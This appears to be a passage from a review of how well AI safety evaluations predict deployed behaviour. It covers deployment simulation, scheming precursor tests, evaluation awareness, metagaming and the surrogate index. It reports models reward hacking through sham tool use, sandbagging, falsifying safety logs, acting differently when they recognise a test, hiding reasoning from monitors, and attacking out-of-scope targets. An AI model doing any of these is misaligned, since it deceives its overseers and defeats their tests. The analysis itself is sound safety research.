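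A developer deciding on a release knows which changes the simulation predicts, but not which rates will actually change a lot. In the published figures, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10. That is still a good record, but the two errors matter. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.2 would help with violent crime less than half as often as GPT-5.1, but the live rate rose by a quarter. It also predicted that sexual content would fall by a third, but the live rate rose by two thirds.

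The challenging prompts were even worse at predicting actual rates. Williams and colleagues converted scores into rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of the three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt about non-violent crime, whereas GPT-5.2 had failed 7.7 percent of them, so the fitted line predicted a production rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 11.4, only slightly lower than GPT-5.2's 13.2.

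### Predicting the rates themselves

OpenAI reports that the simulation's forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 releases. A typical miss would be a forecast of 15 per 100,000 when the true rate is 10 per 100,000. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in quality.

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
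| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, false claims about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. In the last three rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the predictions.

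To compare the forecasts formally, Williams and colleagues gave each one a penalty that grows as the observed result becomes less likely under the forecast. If p is the forecast rate and q the observed rate,

penalty per reply = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

The simulation had a lower penalty than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty across all categories was higher, so there was no evidence that it did better (p = 0.66). Compared with the challenging prompts, the simulation had a lower penalty in 6 of 9 categories and a lower average penalty (p = 0.047).

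The simulation's comparison with the previous rates depends on very few categories. Relative to that baseline, fabricated facts added about 100 penalty points per 100,000 replies to the simulation's score and calculator hacking added 57, while false claims about tools removed 97. The other 17 categories together added about 5. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the lower average penalty. Extremism contributed about one point, because this kind of penalty gives most weight to common behaviours. That is a reasonable way to score forecasts of rates, but it gives a fabricated fact the same weight as help for a terrorist.

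The simulation's forecast was closer to the live rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the live rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the 9 more stable categories. Part of this difference is built into the comparison, because the previous rate is bound to be a good forecast where little changed.

### When the forecasts were made

Williams and colleagues registered the forecasts in the table on April 20, 2026, after the release of GPT-5.4 but a day before they first looked at the live results, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit them. They had registered an earlier set on March 6, before the release, and then made the simulation more realistic. After looking at the results, they found two mistakes in the baselines. They had miscalculated the rates predicted from the challenging prompts, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts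 as 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better than it was.

| One-sided p-value | Against previous rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, live results unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Revised forecasts, baselines corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

When OpenAI decided to release GPT-5.4, only the forecasts in the first row existed, and they did not significantly beat either baseline. Williams and colleagues say the final result against the challenging prompts should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcome. They deserve credit for publishing all three rows, which also show how much a result based on 9 or 20 categories can change when one number is revised.

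### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as though it had run a search. A training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools, so GPT-5.1 learned to open the browser unnecessarily. This became the most common form of deception in that model's live use.

After GPT-5.1 was released, Williams and colleagues tested whether a simulation could have revealed its calculator hacking beforehand. They had GPT-5.1 continue old GPT-5 conversations, and their automated search found the behaviour. A fixed set of test requests might well have missed it, because nobody had thought to write a test for it. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, and they call the result limited evidence of the search's sensitivity.

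For GPT-5.4, researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000 live conversations, but they found no new kind. The conclusion that the prediction held assumes that their search never misses a behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find.

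The simulation did much worse at forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would do it. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue its own live conversations, which separates two sources of error:

forecast ÷ live rate = (forecast ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations ÷ live rate)

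The first factor measures the effect of using older conversations, in which people may have asked for different things. The second measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example in the software that runs the model or in what its tools return. The effect of older conversations was at most about 2.5-fold in any category. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for an error of at least eightfold, which is plausible because the behaviour depends on a working browser.

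Williams and colleagues find this encouraging, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. They suspect the main fault was running the model through different software from the live product, and they have since fixed this. The two kinds of error can cancel out, so fixing one may make some forecasts worse.

Tool use remains difficult to test because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, and letting an unreleased model do this on real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 tasks by OpenAI's own staff, a second model simulated the tools' responses, and a third model tried to pick the real transcript from a pair. When the simulator had no extra help, the third model chose the simulated transcript only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose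 to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, when the simulator received the original transcript, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. However, looking real to a model is another surrogate, because such transcripts can still contain the wrong rate of rare misbehaviour. In this setting, GPT-5.4's simulated and live rates were roughly within the margin of error.

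### Judged as a trial-level surrogate

Across 60 pairs of forecast and live rates, from three releases and 20 categories, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This mostly shows that the simulation distinguishes common failures from rare ones. Fabricated facts are about 70 times as frequent as extremist content in GPT-5.4's live use, and any forecaster who knew that would get a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the live rates, compared with about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, which contain no information about GPT-5.4.

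To meet the trial-level standard, larger changes in the score must go with larger changes in the outcome. In the 27 cases of disallowed content, the correlation between predicted and actual changes, again on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.6. This gives an R² of about 0.36, compared with 0.83 for the rates themselves. Random error in the counts lowers this figure, so the true relationship may be stronger. But the 27 cases come from only three changes of model, like nine outcomes measured in each of three trials, and pooling them can mislead in the same way as pooling different kinds of product change.

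The live comparison was also not randomised. Each model served users in a different period, so its live rate reflects the season, the news and updates to the system prompt as well as the model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, so part of the change they attribute to a new model may be ordinary fluctuation. A simulation that correctly isolates the model's own effect could therefore appear inaccurate when compared with the live rates.

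Changes in the simulated rates are more reliable than the rates themselves, because some errors affect both models equally. For harassment, the simulation gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the live rates were 56.0 and 63.4. A developer could multiply GPT-5.2's live rate by the proportional change in the simulation, which gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its live rate than the raw forecast. The same correction improves the forecast for hate but worsens it for non-violent crime, from 12.0 to 8.0, when the live rate was 11.4.

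A more basic limit is that the same grader produced the forecasts and the live rates. If GPT-5.4's harmful replies were subtler than before and the grader missed half of them in both the simulation and live use, the forecast would still look accurate. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already checked for its system cards, but their study can't test those graders. It shows how well simulated replies match live ones when the same grader judges both. It has no data on whether the flagged replies led to harm.

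For the nine mostly deceptive behaviours, the grader also reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already describes a model that is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The grader could flag less deception from such a model, in both the simulation and live use, even if the model behaved no differently.

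Williams and colleagues also note that the simulation cannot include requests that people will make only once a model has new abilities, and that it cannot find very rare failures. OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate it can detect in practice at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends keeping adversarial tests for anything rarer. All the evidence comes from one developer, which had a reason to hope the method worked.

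### Forecasts for later models

Each new release could add a comparison between simulated and live rates, but the next one, GPT-5.5, did not. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, gave simulated rates but called the method experimental and reported "significant biases" in some estimates. By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's live rates, as its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledged. OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks in future. Changing the laboratory test partway through a series of medical trials would cause the same problem.

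For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, OpenAI compared its simulation with one for GPT-5.5, to remove errors that affect both. It predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Only two changes were statistically significant, at a lenient threshold and without correction for the number of categories. Sexual content was predicted to rise by 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and bad responses on mental health to fall by about 40 percent. On the challenging prompts, however, failures on sexual content fell slightly, from 5.6 to 5.2 percent, and failures on gore rose from 20 to 29 percent. Live rates for these categories would help show which method is more accurate.

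The card also gives a median simulation error of 1.2-fold, down from the earlier 1.5. The two figures are not comparable because the newer one comes from replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, which leaves out any change in what users ask. The lower figure shows that the environment has become more realistic, but not that forecasts for new models have improved by the same amount.

By September, OpenAI was also using simulation for agents. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

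### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's logs, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), both at OpenAI, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to older versions of ChatGPT and agreed to publication. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the live rates in 19 categories.

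The old WildChat conversations were surprisingly useful. In the main study, which used three of the models, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent logs. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in deployment, although the conversations predate the behaviour.

Across all models and categories, WildChat rates had a correlation of 0.65 with live rates, which again mostly reflects which failures are common. Ranking the five models within each category is more informative. The WildChat and live rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, too high to be chance. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in live use, they were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An outside auditor could use these predictions to decide which models to examine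 more closely, but they are not accurate enough to certify that a new version is safer.

The forecasts were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour that are most common when a model works with tools or on long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other categories. They must have calculated this differently from the average error of 3.6-fold that they give for all eight misalignment categories, since those eight include the six. Their formal comparison, which allows for the noise in rare events, also found significantly worse forecasts for the six. The forecasts were worse because the sampled conversations date from 2023 and contain little of the work people now give models. About two thirds of them have at most two user messages, and 3 percent are only a greeting.

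Outside auditors usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average forecast error for the misalignment categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Errors increased most for concealed uncertainty, to about three times their previous size, because a grader can hardly tell from a confident answer alone that the model had doubts.

### Tests that predict other tests

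When evaluators lack deployment data, they often check one test against another. Agreement would be some evidence for both tests if they were independent and designed to measure the same thing.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined whether its early-warning tests for scheming had worked. A model schemes when it secretly works against its developers or users. Apollo wrote the early-warning tests in May 2024 to measure abilities that scheming would require. In one, a filter blocks a word that the model has to put in an email, and the model must notice this and change the filter. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which it gives the model a goal and lets it discover that its developers or users want something else. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares results from the two sets of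 tests for 22 models, each of which took every test 100 times.

The early tests explained little of the variation in the scheming scores. A developer would want a rule such as "no model that scores below 0.3 on the early tests scores above 0.1 on scheming", but when Apollo tried many pairs of thresholds, the reliable rules were mostly trivial. The easy versions of the tests, which contain hints, had some predictive value, but the hardest versions had none or were misleading. Each of the hardest versions depended on one unusual insight, such as suspecting that something was altering the model's own output. Many capable models therefore scored zero on them, so a low score would have been falsely reassuring.

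Apollo presents this as a rough analysis, and it compares test results only with other test results, so it contains no evidence about scheming in deployment. The scheming tests may themselves be poor measures, since they mix what a model can do with what it tends to do. Still, both sets of tests came from the same organisation, covered the same models and targeted closely related abilities. If scores on one set don't predict scores on the other, a developer needs good reasons to expect them to predict behaviour in real use.

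Sheahan and Carroll found the opposite for another pair of tests. They used GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour in 15 models' replies to 10,000 WildChat conversations. The models came from four companies, and eleven of them also had published scores from Petri, a tool developed at Anthropic in which one model plays out invented scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resisting oversight. For those eleven, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

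This agreement is surprising, because ordinary chats should rarely provoke the behaviour that Petri tests for. Some general quality of a model may show up in both Petri's tests and ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as invented facts or poor refusals, which would make it weak evidence about rare and serious ones. They do not know which explanation is right. Release dates might also explain much of the agreement. Models improved over time on both measures, so two quite different tests would rank old models below new ones. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a better check.

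A shared style of grading can also produce agreement. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and analysed the 48 that gave usable results. Grading by a language model, when two benchmarks shared it, strongly predicted that they would agree, whereas a shared subject, such as reasoning or refusal, did not. Language models produced both the WildChat and Petri scores. Replacing the WildChat grader with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but that does not rule out faults common to such graders.

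Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently, and for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs produced almost unrelated or even opposite rankings. Some safety scores correlated more strongly with general ability than with each other. One well-known bias test states only that Maria and John go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, but a model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on this test correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, so a developer can't conclude from a new model's higher score that it is less biased.

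Sound safety tests can disagree because "safety" covers many kinds of behaviour. A model that refuses more harmful requests tends to refuse more harmless ones too, so as its score for one kind of error improves, its score for the other should get worse. The problem is when a developer uses one number to represent all these behaviours.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested that use with four safety benchmarks for agents. Three of them covered the same 18 models, released in 2024 and 2025, and ranked them quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, came first on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks. It came last at recognising harmless transcripts on R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well through incompetence. R-Judge's main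 score is flawed in a different way, because a program that labelled every transcript unsafe would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models tested.

AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test agreed most strongly, with a correlation of 0.72 after allowing for the models' general knowledge. Both are meant to test whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and the correlation is modest evidence that they do. Wang and colleagues stress that none of their comparisons estimates harm in deployment.

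They also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Among their first seven models, those with better AgentHarm scores tended to be worse at recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64), which looked like a trade-off between caution and judgement. Across all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

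## What happens when a model can tell that it is being tested?

An AI model can respond to being tested, because it reads the test request before answering, and the request may contain clues that no real user wrote it. If the model then answers differently, the developer measures behaviour that users will not get. People in a drug trial may also change their habits because researchers are watching, but the arrhythmia drugs themselves acted the same way whether or not the patient wore a heart monitor.

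A developer observes the evaluation result S under test conditions and the deployment outcome Y outside them, so an intervention that changes only how the model behaves in tests can change S without changing Y.

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to detect a test, statements in its reasoning that it is being tested, and resulting changes in its behavior. Only the changes in behavior bias the score, but most published figures concern detection and statements because those are much easier to measure.

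### How recognition biases a score

Suppose a model recognises a share r_test of test conversations and mistakes a share r_live of real conversations for tests. It produces bad outputs at rate q when it takes a conversation for a test and at rate p when it doesn't. If the conversations are otherwise alike,

live rate − test rate = (r_test − r_live) × (p − q)

The gap is zero if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test (p = q), even if it recognises every test. The gap is also zero if the model is equally likely to suspect it is being tested in real conversations and in tests, even if suspicion changes its behaviour completely.

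In an invented example, a model produces bad outputs 1 percent of the time when it does not think it is being tested (p) and never when it does (q). It mistakes 5 percent of live interactions for tests (r_live). An update raises the share of tests it recognises from 50 to 90 percent and changes nothing else. The measured rate of bad outputs falls from 0.5 to 0.1 percent, while the live rate stays at 0.95 percent. Prentice's fourth criterion fails here because the relationship between the test score and the live rate depends on the model version.

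As with grader errors, the main danger when comparing model versions is that the gap between behaviour in tests and in deployment may change from one version to the next. This is likely if newer models recognise more tests.

### How often GPT-5.2 recognised tests

Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2, using ordinary tests (scheming scenarios, impossible coding tasks, a mathematics competition and ordinary programming problems) and live ChatGPT conversations. To see whether the model could tell the two apart, they gave a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Other monitors checked the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (one that checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and for any reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee it.

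| GPT-5.2 | Tests | Live conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% (all tests) | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 62–76% (alignment tests) | 0.12% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious format clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on live conversations involved users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

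With these detection rates, the gap would be at least 93 percent of any difference between p and q. If the model produced bad outputs in 1 percent of the conversations it took for real and in none of those it took for tests, its rate of bad outputs would be at most 0.011 percent in tests, against 0.95 percent in live use. This is close to a worst case. A model that can identify a test when asked may not have considered whether it was being tested while it was working, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out about this kind of measurement.

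Models can also represent the difference between testing and deployment internally without mentioning it in their output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In each model, the probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, which means that, given one prompt of each kind, it would give the test prompt the higher score more than 70 percent of the time. A developer who checks only a model's written reasoning may therefore miss some cases in which the model recognizes a test.

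### Anti-scheming training

In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert actions such as secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, but the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested. The rate may have fallen because the model became more honest, because it became better at recognizing tests, or both.

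To separate the two causes, the researchers edited the model's reasoning partway through a task and let it continue. Removing statements about being tested made covert actions more common, and inserting such statements made them less common. This is causal evidence that awareness of being tested lowered the measured rate.

The experiment didn't show how much of the fall from 13 to 0.4 percent came from awareness of being tested. Deleting a sentence from the model's reasoning may not stop it from recognising the test, because the clues that prompted the sentence remain. The model may also react to the edited reasoning because it is unusual text.

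If the training changed only how often the model recognises tests, and the model never acts covertly in a test it recognises, the share of unrecognised tests would have had to shrink by 97 percent to produce the whole fall in covert actions. That is a large shift, so better conduct probably explains part of the improvement. But a shift that large is possible, since GPT-5.2 later identified nearly every test when asked.

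### Metagaming

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that this reasoning grew in o3 during training meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. Over part of that period, the share of alignment-test runs in which o3 mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no such tests. The share of ability-test runs in which o3 mentioned an alignment test stayed at zero.

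They also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading, rewards or oversight that aren't part of the task's scenario. The term comes from tabletop games, where it describes players who use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Metagaming became more common on both ability tests and alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

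A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use, and o3 sometimes used the words for these settings almost interchangeably. A model can also misjudge what the grader rewards, so more metagaming does not necessarily lead to a better score. For example, it may correctly infer that it is in an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying a dangerous instruction.

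The results for o3 varied by test. In one test, the model fills in a private survey and then has to give a safety board a copy, which it can falsify. The model reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it began. Another test checks for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that a high score will block its deployment. Between a late stage of capability training and the released model, metagaming on this test rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent of runs, and misconduct rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

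On a test of whether the model falsifies safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent over the same period, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the later training had taught the model to behave well for the intended reasons or only to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. They warn that training directly against such thoughts could just make them harder to see.

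Metagaming also matters after release. A model that behaves well because it expects a monitor to catch misbehavior may misbehave wherever it believes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody is monitoring it. A realistic test would miss this if the model expected monitoring during the test but not in some parts of real use.

### Does awareness change what current models do?

Recent models often mention that they are being tested, though the rate does not rise with every release. Anthropic reported a significant increase for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that Apollo's tests found a rate of 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16 percent for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Apollo found rates of 41.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra at one reasoning-effort setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Its figure for GPT-5.5 in that comparison was 27.7 percent rather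 than 43, so the rate evidently depends on the exact model version and test conditions.

Astra scored well on Apollo's tests. In one scenario, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

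Developers have begun to look for cases in which a model's awareness of being tested affects its decisions. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. A second model identifies these cases from the written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that this doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour. Astra's rates of oversight gaming were higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's on some tests and lower on others.

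Anthropic's method for Claude Mythos 5.2 also uses the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how strongly the model's awareness of being tested is connected to what it does. The judge linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, rightly objects that the system card doesn't give the direction or size of the effect. The choice might be to refuse a harmful request or to word a reply differently, and a reader can't correct a misbehaviour rate without knowing which.

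*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. A developer comparing the two models with the line included would have found a reduction of 46 percentage points, twice the 23 points found without it.

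These results come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Being told about a benchmark is also different from noticing one. Still, Fable 5.2 cheated on a flawed task from a public benchmark, though it almost never cheated on most of peralice's other honeypots. Fable 5.2 also seemed to peralice to overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, which had cheated about three times as often on the honeypots.

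Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. With a clearer prohibition, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, q is higher than p and the test overstates the risk. The institute had not determined whether Astra was attacking only such targets when OpenAI published its findings.

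### Evidence that recognition often changes little

Several experiments suggest that a model can recognise a test, and state this in its output, without behaving much differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Knecht and colleagues inserted and removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models, much as the researchers had done with o3, and found at most small effects on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports a finding by Nayan and colleagues that the abilities to recognise a test, act on the recognition and control it vary independently. A high detection rate is therefore a reason to check a score for bias, but it doesn't prove that the score is biased.

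Researchers can also suppress a model's recognition of a test by altering its internal activity, which is called steering. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises an experiment in which Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. The model cooperated more with misuse, but the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. A model's score may therefore be biased for one behaviour and fairly sound for another. In other models, the size and direction of the effects have varied. Steering may also change more than the model's belief about the test, so a small effect doesn't prove that awareness is harmless.

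OpenAI made a simpler check on the simulated coding tasks, where Astra had received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, the reduction was 57 percent. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, but unstated awareness still might, especially since Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's.

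### What realistic tests can settle

A developer who can't stop a model from acting differently in tests can try to make the tests harder to recognise. Deployment simulation does this by replaying real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues found that all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their live values. The detector therefore labelled at most 14 percent of simulated conversations as tests. In the example with a live rate of 0.95 percent, a simulation would measure a rate of at least 0.86 percent, while the ordinary tests would measure almost zero.

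The simulation also predicted how often GPT-5.4 would say in live use that it was being tested. The forecast was 2.7 per 100,000 replies and the live rate was 2.2, a large drop from GPT-5.2's 10.3. This supports using simulation for ordinary chat.

Agents that use tools have more opportunities to notice signs that they are being tested. In the simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of testing in 9.6 percent of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original work by a mixture of models. OpenAI puts more weight on how often a judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one. This happened 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra or later models may notice clues that Sol misses.

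Realistic tests are hardest to build for the rare situations that matter most. Ordinary logs contain few chances to sabotage safety research or attack a company's network, so replaying them gives almost no evidence about how a model would respond to one. The developer has to invent these situations, and models reason most about oversight in invented scenarios. A real chance to do damage would contain no clues that it was a test, but offering one is too dangerous. The developer may also have no real cases from deployment to compare with the staged ones.

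A highly unusual real situation may also look like a test. The UK AI Security Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. If a model attacks only systems it believes are fake, the risk depends on how often it mistakes real systems for fake ones. A fully simulated test can't measure this because it contains no real systems.

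## Does a validated score stay valid after a model or product update?

Even if a developer has shown over many past updates that a safety score predicts harm among users, relying on it for the next update requires comparability, the assumption that the relationship between score and harm still holds. Rerunning the test can't check this assumption, because the test measures only the score.

### The surrogate index

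Economists need the same assumption when they judge a policy whose effects take years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two datasets for this purpose. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the intervention and some early measurements, but not the long-term outcome. The second records the same early measurements and the long-term outcome for other people, but not the intervention. Both also record the context X, such as each person's age and earlier earnings. From the second dataset, Athey and colleagues estimate a surrogate index:

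index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The index is the average outcome Y among people with early measurements s in context x. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment, then estimate the intervention's effect on Y as the difference between the average index in the treated and control groups.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Assignment to treatment must be random, at least among people with the same X. Prentice's fourth criterion must also hold among people with the same X. The third assumption is comparability:

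E[Y | S = s, X = x] in the past data = E[Y | S = s, X = x] in the new case, for every s and x

The past data must also cover the combinations of s and x that occur in the new case, because the developer needs data on those combinations to learn the relationship there. Statisticians call this requirement overlap.

For an AI model, S could be the grade of a live conversation, X its topic and Y harm to the user. A developer would measure how often harm followed a pass or a fail on each topic in older versions, then use those rates to estimate harm from the new version's grades. With offline scores, comparability has to hold for whole updates, and Schultzberg's intervention classes are one way to choose X to make that plausible.

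Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme that ran at four California sites. They used three sites to learn how employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters relate to employment over nine years. They then predicted the programme's nine-year effect at the fourth site, Riverside, and came close to the true figure. But they could check the prediction only because someone had followed the Riverside participants for nine years.

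Normally the outcome is missing for everyone in the experiment, and then the data cannot contradict the assumptions. Athey and colleagues prove that, apart from overlap, the three assumptions together have no testable implications in the two datasets. They add that comparability is a strong assumption that researchers rarely discuss. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), on the long-term effects of product experiments, likewise points out that comparability assumes one common relationship in data that may vary greatly.

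### Predicting clicks with a language model

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) applies the surrogate index to experiments in which a language model stands in for the human participants. The model predicts how a person would respond to each version of a product. This prediction is the surrogate S, and the human response is Y. This use of models differs from safety testing but relies on the same assumptions, and the predictions can be compared with what people did.

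Their theorem starts with a calibration function, μ(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s], which they estimate from an experiment with people. It then gives the human effect as

effect on Y = average of μ(X, S) with the new version − average of μ(X, S) with the old version

The proof averages over the possible values of S, as in the derivation from Prentice's criteria, so the same function μ applies to both versions. By comparability, the μ learned from people still applies where only the model's predictions are available. Those predictions don't have to be accurate before calibration, which can correct predictions that are always too low or too cautious.

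Persson and colleagues tested this on 417 headline experiments from the Upworthy archive in which one headline was a question and the other was not. They asked GPT-4o mini ten times for each headline's click rate and averaged its answers. Among real readers, the click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for the questions. The raw predictions were also lower for the questions, but by only 0.045 points, or 39 percent of the human effect. The two most flexible calibration methods raised this difference to 0.072 and 0.079 points. Persson and colleagues say that calibration closes the gap because the remaining difference could be due to chance, which is generous given that about a third of the effect was still missing.

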